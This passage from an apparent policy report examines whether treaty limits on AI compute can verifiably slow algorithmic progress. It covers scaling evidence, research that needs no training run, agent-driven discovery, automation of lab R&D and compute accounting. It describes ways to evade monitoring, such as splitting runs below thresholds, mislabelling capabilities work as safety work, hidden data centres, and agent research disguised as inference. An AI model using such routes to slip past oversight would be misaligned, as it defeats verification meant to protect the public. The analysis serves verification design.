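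The trend is more favourable to monitoring. Excluding methods that used negligible FLOP, the compute used to develop a new method grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14. Computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. Seven of the eight methods on the list from 2024 took more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with five of the 28 from earlier years.

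Barnett calculates that if the growth continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might slow algorithmic progress, and would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025. But the growth may mostly reflect researchers using whatever hardware they have. Experiments with more hardware also used more FLOP, and a trend from years when chips were plentiful is a poor guide to what researchers would do under a treaty.

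Barnett presented the study at a workshop, and MIRI describes it as "some initial work" on the question. The study concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

A method that researchers find with few chips may need many chips to be useful. Researchers measure a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given result. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress treat this gain as the same for small and large runs, but it may differ.

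Suppose that, as scaling laws imply, a model's loss approaches some minimum as compute C grows, and that the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to C^(−α) with an old method and C^(−β) with a new one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

gain = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger, the gain grows with the size of the run, so a small test understates the gain in a large run.

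A 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Starting from that estimate, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers with and without well-known improvements, such as better ways to encode the order of words and better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters. Most of these improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together with the move to the Transformer itself, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

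The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one, and the team's fitted curves imply a factor of about 77 at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. Removing the improvements made to Transformers after 2017 hardly changed the slope of the curve, so those improvements seem to help about equally at every size.

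Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360. It is the product of three parts:

- the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, a factor of 352
- a better balance between model size and amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, a factor of 3.7
- all the other improvements they counted, a factor of 2.6

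On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the two changes that help more in larger runs. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold. Better data and untested methods may explain why the estimated total falls short of 22,000-fold.

They conclude that limits on compute, including regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers would lose the extra gains that come with larger runs, and researchers might never recognise some good methods, because a method that looks mediocre or even harmful in a small test could be excellent in a large one. Evidence that a method improves with scale can also be faint, as with a model design called Untied-Grow. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of 0.1168 for this design, compared with 0.1113 for the ordinary one.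 By the formula above, its relative gain grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. If the curves held that far, the gain would nearly double between a run of 10^19 FLOP and one of 10^25.

The evidence for such large effects relies on a long extrapolation. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the sizes for which Gundlach and colleagues draw conclusions. They have since revised their estimates, but the gap to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is still about as wide. They acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the Transformer's lead. Their study does not cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

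Even if the extrapolation is right, it is of limited help to a treaty, because the gain of 3,360 applies to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is barely above the point where MIRI's draft starts monitoring and 77 times below its ban threshold. A developer working just under 10^24 FLOP would get nearly all the benefit of scale that the study measures, while someone limited to a few chips for a few days would lose much more of it.

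### Can a small experiment predict a large one?

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago divided well-known methods into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help little or do harm until the run is large. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. They classed both as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, each gave a gain of about 1.7.

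They then tested five of the methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two were compute-dependent ways of simplifying attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another. These made the small model worse, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, but the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger model. The other three methods, which were compute-independent, together gave a gain of about 3.5 in the small model and 1.8 in the larger one.

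These results only weakly support the classification. The compute-dependent methods never showed a benefit, and the combined gain from the supposedly independent ones fell by half when the model doubled in size. One of the two attention methods is mainly meant to speed up inference, which a test of training efficiency does not measure. The team could not afford larger runs.

Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, drew a stronger conclusion from it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so a shortage of chips would hold back the most important research. The Transformer's history only partly supports this claim. Google's researchers developed it on one machine, where its advantage was obvious, although most of the benefit came later. The study itself defines compute-dependent methods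 by the amount of compute at which their main benefits appear, and says that researchers may often identify them in smaller experiments.

The researcher Tom Davidson objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders have. Experiments of this middle size may be enough to find methods that work well at scale.

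How well a treaty can cover this research depends largely on whether Josephson's middle-sized experiments are necessary or merely convenient. Under the earlier assumptions, 100 H100s running for a week perform about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft would require approval for a single run of that size and put the chips in a monitored facility. If researchers can find good methods with 16 chips or fewer, the draft would not cover that work.

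Some developers' experience suggests that small tests can mislead. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large. Ho adds that reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it.

Researchers are getting better at small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, found that small models follow scaling laws if researchers very carefully choose their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. When the team tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, it could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The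 share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% for a model of 4 million parameters to 28.1% for one of 134 million.

This careful search takes little compute. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip, so 16 chips could test 256 combinations in less than a day. Even on an H100, each run would use at most about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/7,000 of the draft's monitoring threshold.

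Lourie and colleagues applied the approach to a dispute that took the field years to settle, over where in a Transformer to put the layers that keep its numbers in a stable range. Their small experiments pointed to the arrangement developers now commonly use, and indicated that its advantage grows with model size. But they knew the accepted answer in advance, and their largest test model had 268 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. They also warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate the exact loss, so the method is better for choosing between designs than for forecasting results.

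OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. That shows that a known training method can scale predictably, but not that a small test can pick the best new method out of many candidates.

Better data may be easier to find with small tests than better model designs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague trained models with combinations of typical recipes and typical public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about seven hours on one H100. At that size, better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes 3.7-fold. Changing both gave about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

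Much of the improvement in data came from better filtering, such as training a program to recognise text that makes models perform better. Researchers can test many filters on small models. But Patel and his colleague think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text, and that small runs miss benefits that appear only at scale. They did not test synthetic data, which companies use widely. Lourie and colleagues expect research on data to need different techniques from research on models.

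### Would a limit change what researchers look for?

All this evidence comes from years in which the leading developers kept using more compute. A treaty would change what is worth inventing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss this in an appendix. The usual model of progress is C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If A doubles, so does C, whatever the size of the run. To show what the findings of Gundlach and colleagues could mean in the extreme, they offer an alternative:

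C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms (A) help only while there is enough training compute (T) to use them. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A to 20 leaves capability at 100 because T is now the smaller number. A permanent cap on training compute would therefore eventually stop progress, even if algorithms kept improving.

Cunningham and colleagues then give a reason to doubt that a cap would work this way. Companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to carry them out. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of small runs. Under a lasting limit, researchers might turn to such methods, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Barnett similarly suggests that strict caps could push researchers towards methods that take less compute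 to develop and are more useful for smaller systems.

Nobody has tested this idea on AI under a real cap. The nearest case is DeepSeek, whose supply of advanced chips was restricted by American export controls. Sanderson and colleagues note that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model of similar or lower performance, although differences in data and hardware make the comparison rough. DeepSeek did invent more efficient methods, but according to Barnett's catalogue, it used between 1.2 × 10^23 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP on each of three of the most important ones. Moderate scarcity led the company to find ways to use a large cluster more efficiently, but not ways to do without one.

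How quickly a strict limit would redirect research depends partly on whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from relative prices was inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary the amounts of labour and computing they give teams, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the chips. The answer will matter more as AI agents take over research work, since they could greatly increase the supply of labour.

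### What a monitoring body would see at each stage

A new method usually goes through four stages, from an idea to its use in a large model. The table compares what monitors would see at each stage under MIRI's draft and under a rule that, like current laws, applies only to runs above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The compute ranges are rough and come mainly from Barnett's catalogue.

| Stage | Usual computing | Under MIRI's draft | Under a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP |
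|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | none | nothing | nothing |
| Small test | up to about 10^21 FLOP, often on 16 H100s or fewer | nothing, unless the chips are in a monitored facility | nothing |
| Validation at scale | about 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, on dozens to 1,000 H100s | runs above 10^22 FLOP and clusters above 16 H100s | nothing |
| Use in a large model | 10^24 FLOP or more | any such run, as a violation | runs above the threshold |

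Computing records don't capture an idea for a better training method, and they include a small test of it only if the researcher's chips are already monitored. Even then, monitors would have to find the test among an enormous number of similar jobs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A record of those experiments would show how many FLOP each one took, but not whether it tested something new.

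The choice of threshold matters most at the validation stage. The draft would cover a single run above 10^22 FLOP, along with its code and data, so inspectors with enough expertise could notice an unfamiliar method before anyone used it in a large model. Current laws would not cover the same experiment.

Researchers who wanted to avoid the draft's inspectors could split the validation into many smaller runs, which would take longer. In a year, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the original experiments behind 35 of Barnett's 36 methods took in total. A company with thousands of chips would do the same work in days. The researchers could not use these small runs to test techniques for joining hundreds of chips, and they would have to guess how their method behaves in runs larger than any they could hide.

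By the last stage the method already exists, and usually other people know it. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both rely heavily on methods that other organisations had published. A monitoring body can read the same papers, so openly published research is the easiest kind to follow. But if one country bans large runs, developers elsewhere can still use what its researchers have published. Inspectors may first discover a laboratory's secret method in the code of a large run, if the laboratory declares one.

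## Which AI research needs no training run at all?

Some work advances AI without even a small training experiment. A researcher can prove a theorem, rewrite a program so that it does the same arithmetic faster, or join another company and explain a method to new colleagues. "No-compute research" is a loose name for such work, because some of it uses AI chips for inference or short checks. Barnett's catalogue lists 36 methods, nine of which took negligible FLOP, but it covers only pre-training and so misses most of this work.

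### Six kinds of work

Training relies on mathematics that first appeared in other fields. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student studying rounding errors, described in his master's thesis an efficient way to trace how each step of a long calculation affects the result. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well the same kind of calculation, which researchers now call backpropagation, could train neural networks. The training program uses it to work out which way to move each parameter.

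Programmers can also make a model cheaper to run without changing what it calculates. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the GPT-5.6 Sol model rewrote its kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and the model's other kernel work cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. Checking a new kernel requires short runs on a chip and no training. But OpenAI also gained more than 15% in efficiency from a small "draft" model, which predicts the next tokens for the main model to check. Improving that draft model took hundreds of experiments and a training run.

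Better prompts and tools can improve a model's results without changing its weights. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a setting that runs four GPT-5.6 Sol agents in parallel on a task. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), this raised the score on a test of command-line work from 88.8% to 91.9%, and on a test of exploiting software flaws from 71.2% to 74.3%. The setting uses more tokens.

Selecting or writing training data can require more labor than computing power. Firms such as Surge AI and Scale AI supply this data, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of how much developers spend on it. They think better filtering of pre-training text is probably a one-time gain, whereas developers may be able to keep expanding post-training data, such as automatically graded practice problems. Someone can write such a problem on a laptop, but it improves a model only when a developer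 trains the model on it.

Better chip designs let every developer run more operations with the same power. Nvidia's H100 performs about three times as many 16-bit operations per second as its predecessor, the A100, while drawing less than twice the power. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on better AI chips, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

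Finally, an organisation can acquire a method that others have already tested by reading a paper or hiring its author. After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers under Project Overcast and gained their knowledge. AI secrets may move even more easily. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that they are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to protect. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore prohibit teaching, publishing and supervising banned research as well as doing it.

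| Kind of work | Use of AI chips | Traces it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | none | notes, drafts, papers |
| Faster, equivalent implementations | short checks | code, a new software version |
| Prompts and tools | inference, for testing and use | code, more tokens per task |
| Training data | none, or inference if a model writes or filters it | files, contracts, payments to suppliers |
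| Chip design | little or none until the chip exists | software licences, factory files, finished chips |
| Movement of ideas | none | papers, messages, changes of job |

### Why outsiders notice so little

Scher observes that chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint. This makes a secret AI project harder to find than past secret weapons programmes. A theorist may need only a notebook, and a programmer's office looks like any other office. Most of the evidence is in documents and people's memories, so a rival state needs access to the files or somebody willing to talk.

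Chip design is an exception because designers depend on specialised software from a few companies, mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and on files specific to the factory that will make the chip. The factory's operator then sees the design. Monitors could watch these companies much as they would watch chip production.

Even a monitoring body that could read every notebook would have trouble identifying the important ideas. Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis came sixteen years before the paper that made backpropagation famous, and an inspector reading it at the time would have seen a study of rounding errors. MIRI's draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, but often nobody can tell whether a new idea will do either. The draft also encourages research on specific applications, such as medicine and climate modelling, which could produce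 a general method by accident. It calls for states to set up secure ways of reporting such discoveries, but researchers can only report the ones they recognise.

These kinds of work also differ in how soon they matter. A theorem or a better set of practice problems has no effect until somebody trains a model with it, and monitors may have a chance to see that run. A new chip matters only after a factory has made it in quantity. Faster kernels and better tools improve existing models at once. Faster kernels could also shorten a secret training run without changing its FLOP total, because each chip would do more operations per second.

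### How many people could push the frontier?

If few people can do this work, a monitoring body could track the researchers instead of their ideas. Scher and colleagues give several counts of such people, depending on whom they include.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | hundreds | common belief, and a lab head's estimate of under 150 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | about 5,000 | 2,708 people credited on six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
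| Attendees of top AI conferences | about 70,000 | attendance estimates |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | about 1 million | headcounts of ten firms |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | millions to tens of millions | users of AI platforms, online students, software developers |

Scher's 2026 paper takes tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate, within a range from thousands to tens of millions.

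The lowest and highest estimates are poor guides to who could do no-compute research. The lab head, David Luan of Amazon, was estimating how many people he would trust with an enormous amount of compute to build a frontier model, and a theorist or a chip designer needs different skills. The hardware total is too broad because Samsung and Huawei, which make many other products, account for more than half of it. The author lists of individual models may be more informative. DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, lists 168, so a few hundred people can build a model near the frontier.

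States have kept track of specialists before. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. MIRI's draft similarly calls for monitoring the employment of people who have worked on restricted topics. That could cover most of today's leading researchers, but it would miss newcomers and people in neighbouring fields, such as a student writing about rounding errors.

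A ban would also discourage people from doing the research. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If 50,000 people had been doing this research, that would leave the equivalent of 500 to 5,000 people working on it. Even 500 is more than twice the number of authors on DeepSeek-V3, though these researchers would be scattered and short of chips.

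### Discovery by inference

These estimates assume that people do the thinking. AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, can now do some of it. They do it through inference, which needs chips but no training.

The clearest demonstration so far is in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They found the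 proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

The agents did not train a model to find the proof, but they depended on one that OpenAI had been training since 28 August, and OpenAI switched them to a version with more training during the search. A treaty that stopped this training in time would have denied them the model, but one that allowed the use of existing models, as MIRI's draft does, would not have prevented the search if it took effect after the training.

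OpenAI's staff also guided the work by choosing the problems, giving different versions to different groups of agents, and passing useful findings between groups. They moved agents to Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in some 50 hours. The effort, which came to involve thousands of agents, started with an inaccurate rumour that others had solved two famous problems. OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem.

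OpenAI has not published how many chips the agents used. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and that the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. If the true cost was between $2 million and $6.5 million, and renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, the agents used the equivalent of roughly 7,600 to 25,000 H100s for 88 hours. A data centre with that many chips would draw around 8 to 25 megawatts, which is close to or above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect one to become visible from outside.

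The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If an agent-hour used the same amount of compute in both, 16 H100s could have done the Euler work in 10 to 32 days, provided the model fitted on them. MIRI's draft would allow a cluster of that size outside monitored facilities. The comparison overstates what a small project could do, however, because OpenAI had enough compute to try many problems and move its agents to the one that looked promising.

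The proof checker Lean can confirm a mathematical proof in hours, but testing a new AI training method usually takes an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up inference or getting better performance out of an existing model, and less with new model designs. If they are right, automation would advance fastest in some of the work that needs no training run.

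### How much research the laboratories have automated

Leading AI companies publish figures on how well agents do research, but they measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents succeeded without human help in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may have come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

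Anthropic says its Claude models "lead" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Claude leads a task when it takes it from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work. About 30,000 agents are at work in the company at any time. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

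People still supply most of the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which an April 2026 model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

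Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing this takes. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI did not say how high it had risen. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on inference. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, note that companies disclose most information about automated research voluntarily or not at all. Bills introduced in Congress in June and July 2026 would require some reports on models that companies use only internally.

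### Easier or harder to see?

Automation could make research more visible, because AI agents, unlike people, need chips to think. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices. Even if the computing cost only a tenth of that, it would keep about three H100s running around the clock at $3 an hour each. A secret team of 50 such researchers would need about 170 H100s, more than ten times the number MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Agents also produce text as they work, which an operator can store. The Navier–Stokes agents produced 2.7 million messages, and no human research group leaves a comparable record. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

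A classifier that separates training from inference would correctly label a research agent's work as inference, so the chips would appear to be doing something permitted. Slow links between groups of chips would hardly hinder this work. To detect the research, inspectors would have to read what the agents were writing, which they could do only on chips they knew about. Agents are also easy to copy, and Scher warns that smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

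Automated research also needs fewer people. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A secret project that made the same trade would have fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer job changes for a rival to notice. Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but that research will need only compute once AI is good enough at it. A list of tens of thousands of experts would then be much less useful. A secret project would still need the weights of a capable model, which a state could take from its own companies or steal from foreign ones.

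Whether automating research helps or hurts verification therefore depends largely on whether monitors know where the chips are. At a declared site, automation turns thinking that nobody could observe into computing that inspectors can record, but at a hidden site it removes many of the people who might have revealed the project. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verifying limits on research, because AI agents could both come up with ideas and test them there.

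Scher and colleagues judged in their draft that inference on the models of August 2025 would not obviously speed up the development of superintelligence much, which made it easier to let ordinary use of existing models continue. They warned that inference would become harder, and perhaps impossible, to monitor the longer capabilities advanced before a treaty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for autumn 2026 suggest that monitoring is already becoming harder.

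## Can research below the thresholds be checked in other ways?

A limit on large training runs misses small experiments because they use too few chips, and it misses research by AI agents because their work looks like ordinary inference. A treaty body could try to cover both by requiring developers to report all their computing and what each part was for. It could also ban certain research outright and look for people or agents who continue it. Reporting covers only companies that disclose their records, while a ban could in principle cover secret projects too, but enforcing it would intrude much further into what people may study and publish.

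### Accounting for compute by purpose

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how much of their compute goes into making models more capable. A government could then limit that share, and companies would shift chips to serving customers or to safety work.

Each company would keep a database with an entry for every job its chips run, including the job's size in chip-hours. An entry for an experiment would record who owned it, when it ran, and the code and data it used. An entry for inference would record the account, the model and the number of tokens, plus the conversation itself unless the company had promised the customer not to keep it. Entries would also identify any AI agent that started the job and any agents the job started, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated experiments back to its beginning.

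The company would then convert different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs. AI classifiers would do some of the sorting and people would do the rest. Capabilities work would include experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports these activities. A project that helped both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would also estimate how many chips were idle as spares, during breakdowns, or in racks not yet in use.

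Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, and 4% for other research, while 7% sits idle. The last 2% serves customers whose conversations later become training data, so it counts toward capabilities research and brings that total to 66%. In a second invented disclosure, a company under a limit uses 20% of its compute for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers.

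Companies might publish such figures every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of, say, 30 projects that they had not counted as capabilities work. These projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities work really went to capabilities, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. At 2%, they would do so less than half the time. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work.

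Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Chief executives and boards would have a personal reason to check what their staff report.

An independent auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak for a real slowdown, because a limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%, nearly a third more. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could complete a run of about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days under the earlier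 assumptions. Accounting this accurate could show that a company had slowed down substantially, but it could not rule out a single forbidden run.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. The purpose of compute use is harder to verify than the amount. Dean and Larsen admit they cannot define capabilities work crisply, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as no company can make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the definition. Cankaya, as described earlier, doubts that totals of this kind are enough between rivals.

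Counting rules also affect how companies behave. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) sets out seven principles for counting development compute, and one of its aims is to avoid discouraging responsible risk management. If safety tests counted against a limit, a company could save compute by testing less. Dean and Larsen's scheme leaves safety work outside the limit, so a company would gain by describing capabilities research as safety research.

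### How companies divide their compute today

Public figures on this division come mostly from press reports and stock-market filings. The most recent are from Anthropic's filing for its 2026 share sale. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and up to another 7% to free access to Claude. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, customers had accounted for up to 44% and research for about half.

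That 66% matches the figure for Dean and Larsen's invented company only by coincidence. Tom's Hardware estimated Anthropic's figure by subtraction, and it includes safety research and everything Anthropic's staff do with Claude. Anthropic says it runs its computing as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Epoch AI relied on press reports that put OpenAI's inference spending at $1.8 billion in 2024. Research and development took around $5 billion. Epoch AI derived its 2025 figures for Anthropic, $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, from projections the company made late that year.

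Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of research spending went to final runs, the ones that produced released models. They used figures from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), which had published their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP of each released model, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a plausible share of capacity in use, and compared it with that spending.

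| Company and period | Research and development, share of compute spending | Serving users, share of compute spending | Final runs, share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025, projected | about 60% | about 40% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34%, including free access | no estimate |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | no estimate | no estimate | 22.6% |
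| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | no estimate | no estimate | 12.3% |

By these figures, OpenAI's final training runs took only about 7% of its 2024 spending on computing. About two thirds went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. A few of those experiments may have been large enough to cross a treaty threshold, but most of the research budget probably went to jobs that a rule about large runs would not cover.

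The estimates are in dollars, though, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without it, the share falls to 12.2%. No company in the table reports how its research divides between capabilities and safety, a breakdown that Dean and Larsen's scheme would need.

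Even perfect accounts of compute would miss progress that comes from using it better. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, was sure that the company's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. The total number of chip-hours would not have revealed this change. A log like Dean and Larsen's might have provided a hint by showing a larger share of compute going to internal inference.

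Anthropic already limits one use of compute by its purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls it wholly inadequate. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. To check either rule, an evaluator would need to know what each employee and agent had used the new model for. Dean and Larsen's log would record this, and they suggest using it to verify such waiting periods.

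### What MIRI's draft would forbid

MIRI's draft treaty goes further and restricts the research itself. A version of the text is on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. There, *Article VIII* names five kinds of restricted research:

- better methods of creating frontier models, if they would improve capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
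- methods for training across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The list of restricted research includes training across scattered computers because such training would make the treaty's other checks easier to evade. An international research division, with a representative from each party, would sort restricted research into two classes. States would have to monitor "controlled" research and show it to the division, and prohibit and prevent "banned" research.

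These categories are broad. Taken literally, the first could cover the faster kernels described earlier, which only make an existing model cheaper to run. The third covers ideas that nobody has had yet. The research division could redefine the categories, or move work from one class to the other, through a procedure set out elsewhere in the treaty. The stated reason for this flexibility is that a definition written around today's stages of pre-training, post-training and inference could soon be out of date, since AlphaGo, a leading AI system in 2016, does not fit neatly into them.

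### Three kinds of violator

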